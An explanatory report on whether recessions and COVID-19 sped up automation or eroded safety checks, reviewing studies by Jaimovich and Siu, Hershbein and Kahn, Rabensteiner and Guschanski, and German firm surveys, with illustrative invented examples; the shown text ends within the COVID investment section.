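# Do crises speed up automation and weaken safety checks? Evidence from recessions, COVID-19, war and AI development

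## Why a crisis could speed up or slow down automation and safety checks

Automation is the use of machines or software for tasks that people did before. Organisations adopt it faster at some times than at others, and economists have long disagreed about whether bad times speed up or slow down adoption. The disagreement matters for any crisis, meaning a sudden shock that makes delay harmful or money scarce, such as a recession, a pandemic, a war or a security emergency.

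Developers and regulators normally check that a new technology is safe before people rely on it, and they keep checking afterwards. This work takes time and money, which a crisis makes scarce, so everyone involved comes under pressure to do less of it.

A crisis can easily affect the adoption of automation and the strength of safety checks differently, though public debate tends to combine the two in the claim that emergencies make organisations automate in haste. A firm short of cash may cancel its order for new machines and dismiss its safety inspectors, which slows adoption and weakens checks. A factory that loses its staff to quarantine may install robots of a type that other factories have run for twenty years, which speeds up adoption without skipping any tests. The two questions therefore need separate evidence.

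### More automation, different automation, or more layoffs

A crisis may lead firms to automate more than they otherwise would have, or it may change which technologies they buy. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) calls an overall acceleration in adoption a "crisis push" and a change of direction a "crisis shift", and notes that both can happen at once. Suppose a company spends its 2020 budget on remote-work software and postpones the warehouse robots it had planned. A survey that asks only whether the company bought new technology during the pandemic will record a yes, which a careless reader will count as a push. Identifying a real push requires an estimate of what the company would have bought without the crisis, based, for example, on its earlier investment plans.

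Job losses are also an unreliable guide to when automation happened, because layoffs can come years after the technology that makes them possible. An insurer might install claims software in 2005, keep its clerks through the boom and dismiss them in 2009. The employment figures would then appear to show a burst of automation in a year when the insurer bought nothing. The same problem affects a much-cited American finding about routine jobs, which consist mostly of tasks that follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping or assembly work. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018), Jaimovich and Siu calculated that 88% of the fall in routine employment per head of population since 1990 happened during recessions or within six months of them, but this figure doesn't show when employers adopted the machines.

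### What speeds up adoption in a slump

*Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2025) divides the arguments between a "Schumpeter hypothesis" that recessions speed up technological change and a "Kaldor-Keynes hypothesis" that they slow it.

The best-known argument for acceleration concerns lost production. Changing how a plant works usually means stopping it for a while, and a stoppage costs little when there are few orders to fill. Take a plant where retooling costs $4m and halts work for three months. The plant earns $1m a month in a boom and $0.2m a month in a slump. (All the figures for this plant are inventions, for illustration only.)

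| | Cost of retooling | Earnings lost during the stoppage | Value of the savings | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | $4m | $3m | $6m | loss of $1m |
| Slump, savings unchanged | $4m | $0.6m | $6m | gain of $1.4m |
| Slump, savings reduced | $4m | $0.6m | $4.5m | loss of $0.1m |

With savings worth $6m, the owner should retool in the slump rather than the boom. But a slump may also shrink the savings, since a machine that cuts the cost of each unit saves less when the firm sells fewer units. If the savings fall to $4.5m, the owner waits, even though the stoppage is just as cheap.

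The argument works only where improvement interrupts production. In the model of productivity growth in Aghion and Saint-Paul's *Virtues of Bad Times* (1998), firms make more improvements in downturns if the work reduces current output, and more in booms if its cost is unrelated to current output. At the invented plant, if engineers could install the new equipment overnight, retooling would cost $4m in a boom or a slump. The owner would gain $2m from it in the boom, but only $0.5m in a slump that cut the savings to $4.5m. The case for acceleration is therefore stronger for an assembly line than for software that a firm can set up while the old system keeps running.

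Layoffs also become easier. Workers with few other offers resist reorganisation less, and Rabensteiner and Guschanski cite evidence that people think job cuts are fairer when an employer is responding to an outside shock. They add that the threat of closure turns managers' attention from growth to efficiency. *Countercyclical Restructuring and Jobless Recoveries* (Berger, 2012) builds a model on this idea, in which firms grow "fat" during booms and shed their least productive workers in recessions. This mechanism doesn't require new machines, so it explains why job losses cluster in recessions at least as well as it explains why adoption might. It should also be weaker where employment law keeps dismissal expensive in both booms and recessions.

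Finally, recessions close weak firms. If the firms that fail are those with the oldest methods, their workers and customers move to better-equipped rivals, and the economy becomes more automated even though no single firm has changed its plans. The evidence that recessions do this is mixed. Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger found in *Reallocation in the Great Recession* that American downturns before 2007 sped up this reallocation, and that it raised productivity more than in normal times. But they found that during the Great Recession, which ran in the United States from December 2007 to June 2009, reallocation slowed and raised productivity less than in earlier recessions.

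### What slows it down

Weak demand reduces the savings from a given machine, and it also discourages firms from buying new equipment, because they buy it when they expect to sell more. Most new technology comes built into that equipment. Firms also learn by producing, so they learn slowly when a plant is half idle. On this view, which Rabensteiner and Guschanski trace to the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Petrus Johannes Verdoorn, a recession delays automation because it delays investment of every kind.

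Uncertainty can give a firm reason to hold off even when the investment looks profitable. When an action is hard to undo, a firm may prefer to wait until it has more information (Eberly, 2020). The gain from postponing is called the option value of waiting. The owner of the plant in the slump, for example, might know only that the savings will turn out to be worth either $9m or $3m, with equal chances. The average is still $6m, so retooling today brings an expected gain of $1.4m. But if the owner can learn the answer within a few months, while the plant is still slack, they can retool only in the good case. That brings $4.4m half the time and nothing otherwise, or $2.2m on average, so waiting is better if the savings missed in the meantime are small. If the answer comes only with the recovery, retooling today is better, because by then the stoppage costs $3m again and the expected gain from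 waiting drops to $1m. The choice can therefore depend on how long the firm expects the uncertainty to last compared with the slump.

Uncertainty rises steeply in recessions. *Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013), a review of the evidence, reports that the VIX, an index of the stock-market swings that investors expect over the next 30 days, averages 58% higher in American recessions. It also reports that disagreement among professional forecasters of industrial production was 64% greater in the recessions between 1968 and 2012. Bloom concludes that uncertainty damages investment and hiring in the short run. But its separate effect is hard to measure, because 16 of 17 large jumps in stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008 coincided with bad news about growth.

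Uncertainty can also encourage some kinds of spending. Investment in equipment and buildings swings widely with the business cycle, while spending on research and development (R&D) falls only mildly in recessions. Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, argue that the difference could come from what a firm learns by waiting. A firm that wants a standard machine can wait to see whether demand recovers, but a drug company can find out whether its drug works only by running a trial. Greater uncertainty makes the trial more attractive, because the company can abandon the drug early if it fails and keep it if it succeeds. By the same logic, a crisis might encourage small experiments with an unproven tool while discouraging large orders for a proven one.

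Firms also need money to retool. In the example, retooling in the slump earns $1.4m, but the owner must find $4m when banks are reluctant to lend. *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment evidence from France* (Berman, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 and found that R&D spending was countercyclical among firms without credit constraints and became procyclical as credit tightened. The pattern appeared only in sectors that rely heavily on outside finance or own few tangible assets. The study covers research, whereas automating mostly means buying what others have already developed. Still, it suggests that the same recession could speed up automation at cash-rich firms and stop it at their indebted competitors.

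### When workers are missing instead of customers

A labour-supply shock, a sudden loss of available workers, affects the decision to automate differently from a fall in customers' demand. If the invented plant stands idle because its staff are ill or cannot travel, installing the machine interrupts little production, as in a recession. But customers still want the goods, so the savings from automation keep their value, and may be worth more if the owner fears that staff will be missing again next year. A fall in demand gives the owner reasons both for and against automating, whereas a shortage of workers mostly favours it. The main obstacle is that the engineers who would install the machine may be stuck at home too.

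Leduc and Liu (2020) studied a related case in *Can Pandemic-Induced Job Uncertainty Stimulate Automation?*, using a mathematical model of the American economy. In the model, a firm with an unfilled job installs a robot if the cost, which varies at random from job to job, is no greater than the value of a working robot minus the value of keeping the vacancy open for a person. When workers' future productivity became less certain, as it might if lockdowns could return at any time, households saved more and demand fell, which made robots less valuable. But robots have the advantage that they cannot be infected, and with the numbers Leduc and Liu chose, this outweighed the fall in demand and automation rose. When workers simply became less productive, with no added uncertainty, the resulting recession was large enough to reduce automation.

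This result comes from a model and is fragile. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to data from 1985 to 2018, a period without a comparable pandemic, and assumed that a robot can replace a worker perfectly. The model also treats illness and distancing as changes in productivity, not as a smaller workforce. Still, it gives a reason to expect that fear of repeated disruption matters more for automation than a single bad period. Real crises rarely involve only one kind of shock, and COVID-19 removed customers and workers at the same time.

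### What a safety check is worth

The work of finding and limiting harm, or safety diligence, has four parts:

- testing before release, to find faults while few people are exposed to them;
- independent review, in which someone with no stake in the release examines the evidence;
- human oversight in use, by a person with the time and authority to question or stop the system;
- monitoring afterwards, which means collecting reports of harm and acting on them.

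A crisis affects these parts differently. Testing and review delay a release, so they are the obvious checks to cut when the release is urgent. Oversight and monitoring don't delay it, but they need staff, so they are more vulnerable to cuts when money is short. An organisation can also rely less on one part and more on another. Under an emergency use authorization, a US power to allow an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, the regulator accepts weaker evidence than approval requires, and later monitoring can make up for some of the gap. In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to a few users first and widens access only if no serious fault appears, so some users benefit while checking continues.

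Less testing is therefore not always worse. A test is worth its delay only if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefit lost while people wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a medical tool would save 10 lives a month on average, counting both the chance that it works and the chance that it has a dangerous fault. A three-month test would prevent 32 expected deaths but lose 30 lives to delay, a net gain of 2. A two-month test would prevent 28 and lose 20, a net gain of 8. Either test is better than none, but the shorter one is better because the third month prevents only 4 more deaths and loses 10 lives to delay.

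Suppose an emergency raises the tool's benefit to 12 lives a month but leaves the danger unchanged. The three-month test now does more harm than good, because the delay leads to 36 deaths and the test prevents only 32. The two-month test still saves 4 more lives than it loses. A regulator would therefore be right to drop the third month, but dropping the whole test would lead to 4 more deaths than keeping the first two months. If the emergency also means many more people use the tool, a fault would kill more people, and the longer test could be worthwhile again.

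This reasoning applies less readily to a recession. A pandemic can make an untested treatment more valuable to the people waiting for it. A developer's cash shortage changes the developer's own costs, but it doesn't change how many lives an early release would save or endanger. A plant owner who misjudges a retooling bears most of the loss, while a developer who skips a test passes much of the risk to users. Cuts to testing therefore deserve more suspicion after a budget crisis than after a medical emergency.

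The length of the delay is not a good measure of diligence either. Crouzet and Eberly's drug company learns from running the trial, not from waiting. Leaving an application unread in a queue for two months protects nobody, so a regulator who clears the queue shortens the process without weakening it.

Erosion occurs when an organisation drops a check that was worth its delay, or worth its cost if it caused no delay. It also occurs when an organisation suspends a check for good reason during an emergency but doesn't restore it once the ordinary balance of harm and benefit returns. A fast approval is not enough to show erosion, and neither is a later failure, since even the better test in the example misses some faults that a longer one would catch. An investigator has to estimate what the missing check would have found and how much harm the wait would have caused, and then see which rules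 are in force a year or two after the emergency.

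## Recessions and routine jobs in the United States and Western Europe

Economists rarely have good records of when firms bought labour-saving machines, so most research on recessions and automation relies on job records. Routine-biased technological change is technical progress that replaces routine tasks and raises demand for other kinds of work. If recessions speed it up, routine jobs should disappear faster in recessions than at other times, as they have in the United States since 1990. But job losses can cluster in recessions even when firms automate at a steady pace, and economists have struggled to find the American pattern in other rich countries.

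### American job losses came in three steps

Jaimovich and Siu used data from July 1967 to December 2017 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They classed sales, office, production, transport, construction and repair work as routine. They classed managerial, professional and technical work as non-routine, along with service work such as cleaning and care. These groups are broad, so all sales work counts as routine, even negotiating large contracts. For each group, Jaimovich and Siu divided the number of people employed by the population aged 16 and over.

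Routine employment per head stayed roughly level until the late 1980s, then fell by 29 log points, or about a quarter, between 1990 and the end of 2017. It dropped 3.5% by the end of the 1990–91 recession and another 1.8% over the next two years, then rebounded slightly and stayed flat for the rest of the decade. It dropped 6.2% in the two years centred on the end of the 2001 recession, and 11.8% during the Great Recession. Manufacturing accounted for only 37% of the lost routine jobs, and construction for 6%.

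The 88% figure given earlier depends on the six-month margins that Jaimovich and Siu added to the National Bureau of Economic Research's recession dates. With these margins, the windows around the three recessions total 70 months, about a fifth of the period. Routine employment fell more than 25 times as fast inside the windows as outside. If the losses had been spread evenly over the period, only about 20% of the decline would have occurred inside them.

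The recessions lasted only 34 of those 70 months, and the margins make up the rest. The losses that Jaimovich and Siu report for each episode suggest that roughly two-thirds of the decline fell within the recessions themselves, though this is approximate because they don't give a separate figure for the 2001 recession. That is lower than 88% but still far above the tenth of the period that the recessions occupied. The 88% figure also depends on the end date. An earlier version of the paper, *The Trend is the Cycle* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012), put the share at 92% using data that ended in 2011, soon after the largest of the three drops.

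Whether we count routine jobs or measure their share of all jobs affects the result more than the choice of time period. The share fell from 56% in 1982 to 42% in 2017, and it had been falling since at least 1967. It also fell during booms, because employers added other kinds of jobs while the number of routine jobs stayed flat. Automation may have caused some of that decline. A bank that doubles its business without hiring another clerk has probably automated some clerical work, but nobody loses a job and the number of routine jobs doesn't change.

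### Steady automation can produce sudden losses

Routine jobs made up 97% of the jobs lost in the recessions that ended in 1970 and 1975. Those jobs later came back, but routine jobs lost in recessions after 1990 did not.

A steady decline on top of an ordinary business cycle would look much the same. Suppose that an economy starts with 100 routine jobs and goes through eight years of boom and two of recession. The business cycle adds one job in each boom year and removes four in each recession year. Automation removes one job every year, in good times and bad. (These numbers are inventions.)

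| Change in routine jobs | Each boom year | Each recession year | All ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business cycle | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| Automation | −1 | −1 | −10 |
| Total | 0 | −5 | −10 |

All ten jobs disappear during the recession, even though the pace of automation never changes. Without automation, the same recession would destroy eight jobs and the boom would restore them, as happened before 1990. An economist who saw only the bottom row might conclude that firms automate only in recessions.

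Jaimovich and Siu made a version of this argument themselves. In their 2012 paper's model of the labour market, technology advances steadily, yet routine jobs still disappear mostly in downturns and employment recovers slowly afterwards.

Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2018), in *Short-Run Pain, Long-Run Gain?*, built a model in which firms adopt technology faster in recessions. As in the retooling example, firms switch to new technology when they have little output to lose, and workers learn new skills when they have little pay to lose. This deepens recessions but shortens the transition to the new technology. The model reproduces the long decline in routine employment and the main features of the Great Recession. Two models with opposite assumptions about when firms adopt technology can therefore both produce job losses concentrated in recessions. Choosing between them requires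 evidence about what firms did, as well as how many people they employed.

### What American employers asked for

In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) looked for that evidence in nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, collected by Burning Glass Technologies, a labour-market data company. They recorded whether each advertisement asked for a level of education, previous experience, computer skills, or "cognitive" skills such as analysis and problem-solving. Workers who meet these requirements tend to become more useful when machines take over routine tasks, so a firm that automates should list such requirements more often.

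Nationally, the share of job advertisements with an education requirement rose from 34% in 2007 to an average of 57% in 2010–15. The recession was only one possible cause, since different firms may have started advertising online and employers may have begun to write longer advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that let them compare the change over time in harder-hit metropolitan areas with the change in less-hit ones, across 381 areas.

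They used each area's mix of industries in 2004 and 2005 to estimate how hard the recession hit it. An area with many car plants, for example, counts as hard hit if car plants across the country shed workers, regardless of what happened at the local plants. This keeps local events, such as a wave of migration, from distorting the measure. They then compared an area at the 90th percentile of severity with one at the 10th.

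By 2010 the share of advertisements with an education requirement had risen by 5.4 percentage points more in the hard-hit area, and in 2015 the gap was still 4.1 points. The gap for experience was 5 points in 2010, and 85% of it remained in 2015. The gaps for cognitive and computer skills were about 2 points each. Nearly all of these gaps came from higher requirements within the same occupations rather than from a change in the mix of jobs on offer.

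In 2007 about a third of job advertisements in both Detroit and Pittsburgh included an education requirement. In the recession that followed, Detroit suffered one of the more severe shocks and Pittsburgh one of the milder ones. By 2010 requirements for education and experience had risen nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit than in Pittsburgh, and they stayed high in Detroit after unemployment in both cities had returned to its earlier level.

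Hershbein and Kahn also used a commercial survey of workplaces to calculate the number of personal computers per employee, based on employment before the recession so that layoffs couldn't inflate the ratio. Between 2006 and 2012, workplaces in hard-hit areas added about 1.5 more computers per employee than those in less-hit areas. The gap is improbably large, and they attributed part of it to extreme values in a few areas, though a smaller gap remained without them. By 2014 the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. If the less-hit areas were catching up, the recession may have affected when firms bought computers more than how many they eventually bought.

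In hard-hit areas, the firms that invested most in computers raised their skill requirements by 30% to 50% more than those that invested least. Hershbein and Kahn found a similar link between skill requirements and investment in buildings and equipment at publicly traded companies.

Routine manual workers, such as machine operators, suffered more layoffs in hard-hit areas, and their employment stayed low. Employers in these areas raised skill requirements for routine office and sales workers, whose pay and employment grew modestly compared with less-hit areas. A salesperson might keep the job but now need to use software to pick out likely customers, a kind of automation that job counts don't capture.

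### Were employers just being choosy?

A simpler explanation for the higher requirements is that when many people are looking for work, an employer can ask for a degree and still fill the post, even if the work hasn't changed. Hershbein and Kahn report that Sasser Modestino, Shoag and Ballance reached this conclusion in 2016, using a version of the same data, after finding that requirements fell again as labour markets improved.

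Hershbein and Kahn found that requirements dipped in 2012 but then rose again, and most of the original gap remained in 2015 even though unemployment had recovered. If employers had raised requirements only because applicants were plentiful, they should have lowered them once applicants became scarce. The gap also remained when Hershbein and Kahn accounted for the local supply of skilled workers, measured by unemployment, employment and resignation rates at each level of education. The firms that raised their requirements early were largely the ones that still had high requirements later. On average, 60% to 70% of a firm's increase between 2007 and 2010 lasted until 2015.

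The evidence on pay and investment is even harder to explain by employers simply being choosier. A surplus of applicants would give employers no reason to buy more computers, and it should lower pay in the jobs where requirements rose most. But pay for routine office and sales work rose in hard-hit areas relative to less-hit ones.

Some employers were probably being choosy. Hershbein and Kahn accept that opportunism could explain why education and experience requirements for routine manual jobs rose at first and then fell back over the next few years. Hard-hit areas also had not fully recovered by 2015, when the employment rate of people without any college education was still about a percentage point lower than in less-hit areas. Requirements could also stay high out of habit if managers reuse old advertisements, and employers may not hire the people their advertisements describe. The sample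 is incomplete too, since Hershbein and Kahn note that only an estimated 60% to 70% of American job postings were online in 2014. Still, lasting requirements, higher pay and more equipment are together better evidence of a change in production than any one of them alone.

The comparison between cities also leaves out any effect common to all of them, such as that of a national banking crisis. Suppose frightened lenders made American firms cut their spending on computers by 10% in Detroit and 20% in Pittsburgh. Because Detroit cut less, the method would record a positive effect of the recession on investment, even though both cities bought fewer computers than in a normal year. Hershbein and Kahn's results therefore support the Schumpeter hypothesis, that recessions speed up technological change, only as an explanation of why some places changed faster than others.

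### The same test in 17 countries

Since 1990, American employment has recovered slowly after recessions. It kept falling for 17 to 23 months after output began to grow again, compared with 2 to 6 months after three earlier recessions. Jaimovich and Siu attribute this to routine jobs that never returned. They calculated that if these jobs had recovered as they did after earlier recessions, total employment would have started to recover within 5 to 7 months.

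Routine jobs have been disappearing in other rich countries too, so similar recoveries should have appeared there. Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with data on 71 recessions in 28 industries and 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They measured growth in each industry's hours worked during a recession and in the two years after it. They tested whether industries with more routine work had done worse relative to other industries since 1986 than before.

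The table gives the change for an industry one standard deviation more routine than average. The figures are roughly percentage points of annual growth in hours, with standard errors in brackets. The first column includes the United States.

| | All 17 countries | United States alone |
|---|---|---|
| Recession year | +0.2 (0.2) | −0.9 (0.7) |
| First year after | −0.3 (0.3) | −2.0 (0.8) |
| Second year after | +0.2 (0.3) | −0.7 (0.9) |

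Only the American figure for the first year after a recession is clearly different from zero. Graetz and Michaels got much the same result when they replaced the measure of routine work with the share of each industry's hours that industrial robots could take over. Using a third measure, based on how much computing and communications equipment an industry used, they found some sign of slower employment growth across all the countries, but only in the first year of recovery.

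Jaimovich and Siu disagree with Graetz and Michaels about recoveries outside the United States. For 14 Western European countries, they compared the jobs gained in the first year of a recovery with the jobs lost in the recession. Before 1990, these countries on average regained more jobs than they had lost. After 1990, employment kept falling during that first year, by about three-quarters of the original loss. The results differ partly because Graetz and Michaels measured growth in hours without dividing it by the size of the preceding loss. But Jaimovich and Siu had no comparable data on routine jobs in these countries, so they could show that European recoveries had become weaker but not that routine work was the reason.

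Both tests concern the years after a recession more than the recession itself. Industry averages can also miss changes in the mix of jobs. For example, an insurer that replaces clerks with programmers may employ as many people as before. A study of European jobs within industries comes closer to answering the question.

### Western Europe after 2008

Rabensteiner and Guschanski studied 15 Western European countries between 2003 and 2018, using a household survey with more than 1.5 million observations of workers. They scored each occupation by how repetitive, structured and machine-paced its tasks are. A food preparation assistant's job, for example, is one standard deviation more routine than average. Over the whole period, hours in such jobs grew 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than hours in jobs of average routineness. Routine work was therefore declining in Europe, as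 in America.

To find out whether the Great Recession sped up the decline, they measured how far each industry's output fell in each country between 2007 and 2009, and compared industries near the severe end of the range with those near the mild end. In the harder-hit industries, the growth of routine jobs relative to other jobs in the same industry was about 2 percentage points a year higher. The difference lasted until 2018.

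This result is possible even if struggling factories were cutting assembly jobs. Suppose that, in a mildly hit industry, ordinary jobs grow by 1% a year while routine jobs shrink by 0.6%. In a severely hit industry, ordinary jobs shrink by 3% and routine jobs shrink by 2.6%, more than four times as fast as routine jobs in the mildly hit industry. These invented figures also produce a difference of 2 points, because routine jobs do 1.6 points worse than ordinary ones in the first industry and 0.4 points better in the second.

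The estimate of 2 points also depends on how Rabensteiner and Guschanski accounted for local events other than the recession. For example, if many routine workers retired in 2009, both output and routine employment would fall, and the recession would appear to have caused the job losses. To guard against this, they predicted each European industry's slump from the slump in the same American industry. Without this step, and with the same controls, the estimate was 0.8 points. Both estimates suggest that routine work declined more slowly in the harder-hit industries, but how much more slowly is uncertain.

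They checked whether routine jobs had followed similar paths in both groups before the crisis and found no significant difference. The check is weak because it covers only a few early years and the estimates are imprecise. For 2004, the margin of error was larger than the effect they were trying to detect.

Investment moved in the direction that the Kaldor-Keynes hypothesis predicts. Between 2007 and 2010, the capital stock grew about 3 percentage points less in severely hit industries than in mildly hit ones, and the gap remained significant until 2013. The gap for computing equipment reached about 10 points in 2012, the only year in which it was even marginally significant. Workers in the harder-hit industries also reported less computer use, but this result, too, was significant only with the American prediction.

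Rabensteiner and Guschanski also found that workers in severely hit industries described their tasks as less standardised after the recession. They take this as a sign of slower automation, citing research which found that computers make the remaining work more uniform. Hershbein and Kahn, however, treat a shift from routine to more analytical work within American office jobs as a sign of faster automation. Both interpretations could be right for the workers each pair studied, so a change in tasks can't show whether automation sped up or slowed down without data on equipment. The European equipment data suggest a slowdown, though the evidence is stronger for capital in general than for computers.

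### Does labour regulation explain the difference?

Rabensteiner and Guschanski suggest that Europe differed because its stricter employment laws keep layoffs expensive even in a recession, so weak demand and uncertainty affect firms' decisions more.

They tested the idea with an index of labour-market freedom from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. It combines rules on hiring, dismissal, minimum wages, working hours and collective bargaining. In 2007 Denmark scored 99.9 out of 100 and Portugal 41.5. Rabensteiner and Guschanski found that routine jobs in hard-hit industries fared worse in countries with less regulation, as their explanation predicts. (A sentence in their introduction has this the wrong way round, but their estimates agree with their abstract and conclusion.)

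However, the effect looks too small to explain the American results. Judging by the size of their estimates, they probably converted the index to a scale from 0 to 1. If so, their figures imply the following effects of a severe recession on the annual growth of routine jobs relative to other jobs, in percentage points.

| Country's score in 2007 | Direct estimate | Estimate using American slumps |
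|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 41.5 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| United Kingdom, 79.0 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| Denmark, 99.9 | −0.1 | +1.0 |

A negative number would mean a severe recession sped up the decline of routine jobs. Even at Denmark's score, the effect is close to zero or positive, and Rabensteiner and Guschanski describe the American labour market as more flexible than any in Europe except Denmark's. Regulation may explain why routine jobs held up better in Portugal than in Britain, but on these figures it doesn't explain why a recession in the United States would speed up their decline.

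The estimates may also be less certain than they appear. They cover only 15 countries, which differ in many ways besides their labour laws. Portugal and Spain, for example, both have low scores, but they also went through the euro crisis, which prolonged the slump and made borrowing harder. Rabensteiner and Guschanski probably understated the margin of error, because they treated thousands of jobs as independent evidence even though every job in a country shares the same score.

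American history offers some support for the regulation argument. When unions were stronger and layoffs harder, routine jobs used to return after recessions. Graetz and Michaels mention the decline of unions, longer unemployment benefits and differences in how firms use technology as possible reasons for slow American recoveries. But computers spread through American workplaces in the same decades as unions declined, so the timing fits either cause.

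Strict dismissal rules could also hide automation in job data. A Portuguese firm might have installed a machine in 2009 and kept its operators until they retired, while an American competitor installed the same machine and dismissed its operators at once. Job records would then show automation only in the United States. Because investment fell in Europe as a whole, this is unlikely to explain the main result, but it could explain part of the difference between countries.

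### When firms bought the equipment

There are fewer data on equipment than on jobs, but they bear more directly on when firms adopted technology. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of computing and communications equipment rose in booms and fell in recessions, like that of other capital. The pattern was the same before and after 1985, and in the United States and elsewhere. Hershbein and Kahn found that hard-hit American cities acquired more computers than others, which is compatible with this pattern because a national slowdown can affect some cities less than others. In Europe, hard-hit industries fell behind others in equipment.

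This evidence makes it unlikely that recessions generally speed up automation, even in the United States. American recessions seem to determine when many routine workers lose their jobs, and the Great Recession probably led firms in the worst-hit cities to reorganise sooner than firms elsewhere. But both could be true even if the country as a whole bought no more labour-saving technology than it would have without a recession.

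Computers and total capital are also crude measures of automation. A new computer may replace an old one rather than a clerk, and a firm's capital includes its buildings. Surveys that ask firms about their purchases and plans, as a German one did during the pandemic, date automation more accurately.

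## COVID-19 and business investment in Europe and the United States

The pandemic gave firms more reasons to automate than most recessions do. Idle plants made retooling cheap, governments gave firms generous support, and machines could not catch the virus. In 2020 and 2021 several economists predicted a wave of automation, but later surveys of what German and Norwegian firms had bought did not match those predictions.

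### Predictions based on exposed jobs

In June 2020 the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll motorway that had gone cashless because of COVID-19, decided to dismiss its 500 toll collectors permanently. Ding and Saenz Molina (2020), in *“Forced Automation” by COVID-19?*, investigated whether the same thing was happening across the United States. They used Frey and Osborne's widely cited list, drawn up in the early 2010s, of occupations that existing technology could probably take over. They counted an occupation as automatable if its estimated chance of automation was at least 70%. These occupations accounted for 61.3 million American jobs in January 2020, including those of cashiers, waiters and office clerks.

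By April these occupations had lost 21.9% of their jobs, against 10.6% in other occupations. By August the gap had shrunk from 11.3 percentage points to 4.2, or about 2.6 million jobs. It was wider, at 5.7 points, among jobs that people could not do from home. Ding and Saenz Molina gave a "tentative yes" on whether COVID-19 had forced automation, but acknowledged that they couldn't observe whether a machine had replaced anyone.

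These figures don't support even a tentative yes. Waiters count as automatable on this list, but they lost their jobs because restaurants closed. Ding and Saenz Molina tried to allow for this by comparing jobs with similar infection risks or in similarly hard-hit sectors, but they still grouped restaurants with shops and transport in one hard-hit sector. More than half of the gap also closed within four months, as employers called people back. The gap was much smaller when Ding and Saenz Molina sorted jobs by how routine they were, as in research on earlier recessions.

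They worried most that the jobs still missing would never return, as they believed had happened after the Great Recession. Between 2007 and 2010, employment fell by 9.7% in automatable occupations and barely changed in the others. By 2018, employment in automatable occupations was 1% above its 2007 level, compared with 11% for the others. Automatable jobs had still not caught up, but by these figures both groups grew by 11% to 12% after 2010. If employers had spent the recovery replacing these workers with machines, automatable jobs should have grown more slowly.

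Chernoff and Warman (2020), in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, made a different list of exposed jobs. They scored each occupation for routine work and for infection risk, which they rated higher for jobs with physical closeness and face-to-face discussion and lower for jobs with outdoor work. Retail salespeople, secretaries and cashiers scored high on both. In a 2021 presentation, Chernoff and Warman estimated that the United States had 25 million such jobs, nearly two-thirds of them held by women. They added that these jobs only had the potential to be automated, and that there was not yet data to show whether employers had automated them.

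### Robots after earlier epidemics

In *Pandemics and Automation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Saadi Sedik and Yoo (2021) measured adoption by using suppliers' records to count new industrial robots in 18 industries and 40 countries. They tracked installations until 2018 to see what happened after SARS in 2003, the H1N1 swine flu in 2009, MERS in 2012 and Ebola in 2014. Four years after an epidemic, industries in the affected countries had installed about 0.7 more robots per 1,000 employees than they otherwise would have, an increase of roughly 20%. The effect was statistically significant only for epidemics with many cases or deaths, or with a sharp economic downturn.

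Much of this evidence comes from 2009, when H1N1 reached 37 of the 40 countries during the global financial crisis. H1N1 accounts for more than half of the cases in the data. Because so few countries were unaffected, Saadi Sedik and Yoo had to compare 2009 with the years around it. Growth in robot use paused at the height of the crisis and then picked up for most of a decade, so an ordinary recovery from the crisis could look like a delayed effect of the flu.

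They tested for this in several ways. Adding a marker for recessions changed the result little, and leaving out H1N1 produced an effect of similar size, though much less certain. But in the remaining cases, it is hard to believe that factories bought robots because they feared infection. SARS was mainly an Asian epidemic, yet the six countries that the study counts as affected are all in Europe. Ebola was an African epidemic, and the countries counted as affected are Spain, Italy, Britain and the United States.

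Industrial robots also have little to do with most of the jobs on the American lists. In 2014 German carmakers had 109 industrial robots per 1,000 employees, while the whole German economy had fewer than 5. The study left out service robots because the records were poor, so even a real rise in factory robots would be weak evidence that machines will replace cashiers or secretaries.

### How much German firms invested

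Between October 2021 and July 2022, Arntz and colleagues surveyed managers by telephone at 3,003 German workplaces, chosen to represent private and public employers of every size. They asked about frontier technology, meaning types of equipment and software developed since the late 2000s. The equipment had to be self-controlled, and the software had to be integrated into a firm's central IT system. Cloud computing, chatbots and smart robots qualify, but personal computers and conventional industrial robots don't.

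Each manager named the firm's most important frontier investment since 2016. If the firm had made it in March 2020 or later, the interviewer asked whether the pandemic was the reason. Arntz and colleagues added questions about secondary investments to catch as many pandemic purchases as possible. Managers also estimated what share of their equipment was frontier technology at the time and about five years earlier, and what share they expected five years later.

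The share of firms making their main investment in office technology fell from just over 6% a year before the pandemic to 3.6% during it. The share for production equipment fell from about 3% to 0.5%, and hardly any manufacturer gave the pandemic as a reason for buying.

These rates leave out secondary investments. With those included, about 26% of firms invested in frontier office technology at least once in the three and a half years before the pandemic, and about 16% did so in the two years after it began, which is slightly more firms per year. The comparison overstates pandemic investment relative to earlier investment, because a firm that invested in both 2017 and 2019 counts only once and because the interviewers searched harder for pandemic purchases. Still, it suggests that investments fell more in size than in frequency.

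To estimate how much smaller, Arntz and colleagues compared firms that had invested at different times with firms that hadn't invested at all, allowing for differences in industry, size, location and workforce. The frontier share of office equipment rose 12.5 percentage points more in firms that invested before the pandemic than in firms that didn't invest, and 5 points more in firms that invested because of the pandemic. In firms that invested during the pandemic for other reasons, it rose 1.7 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

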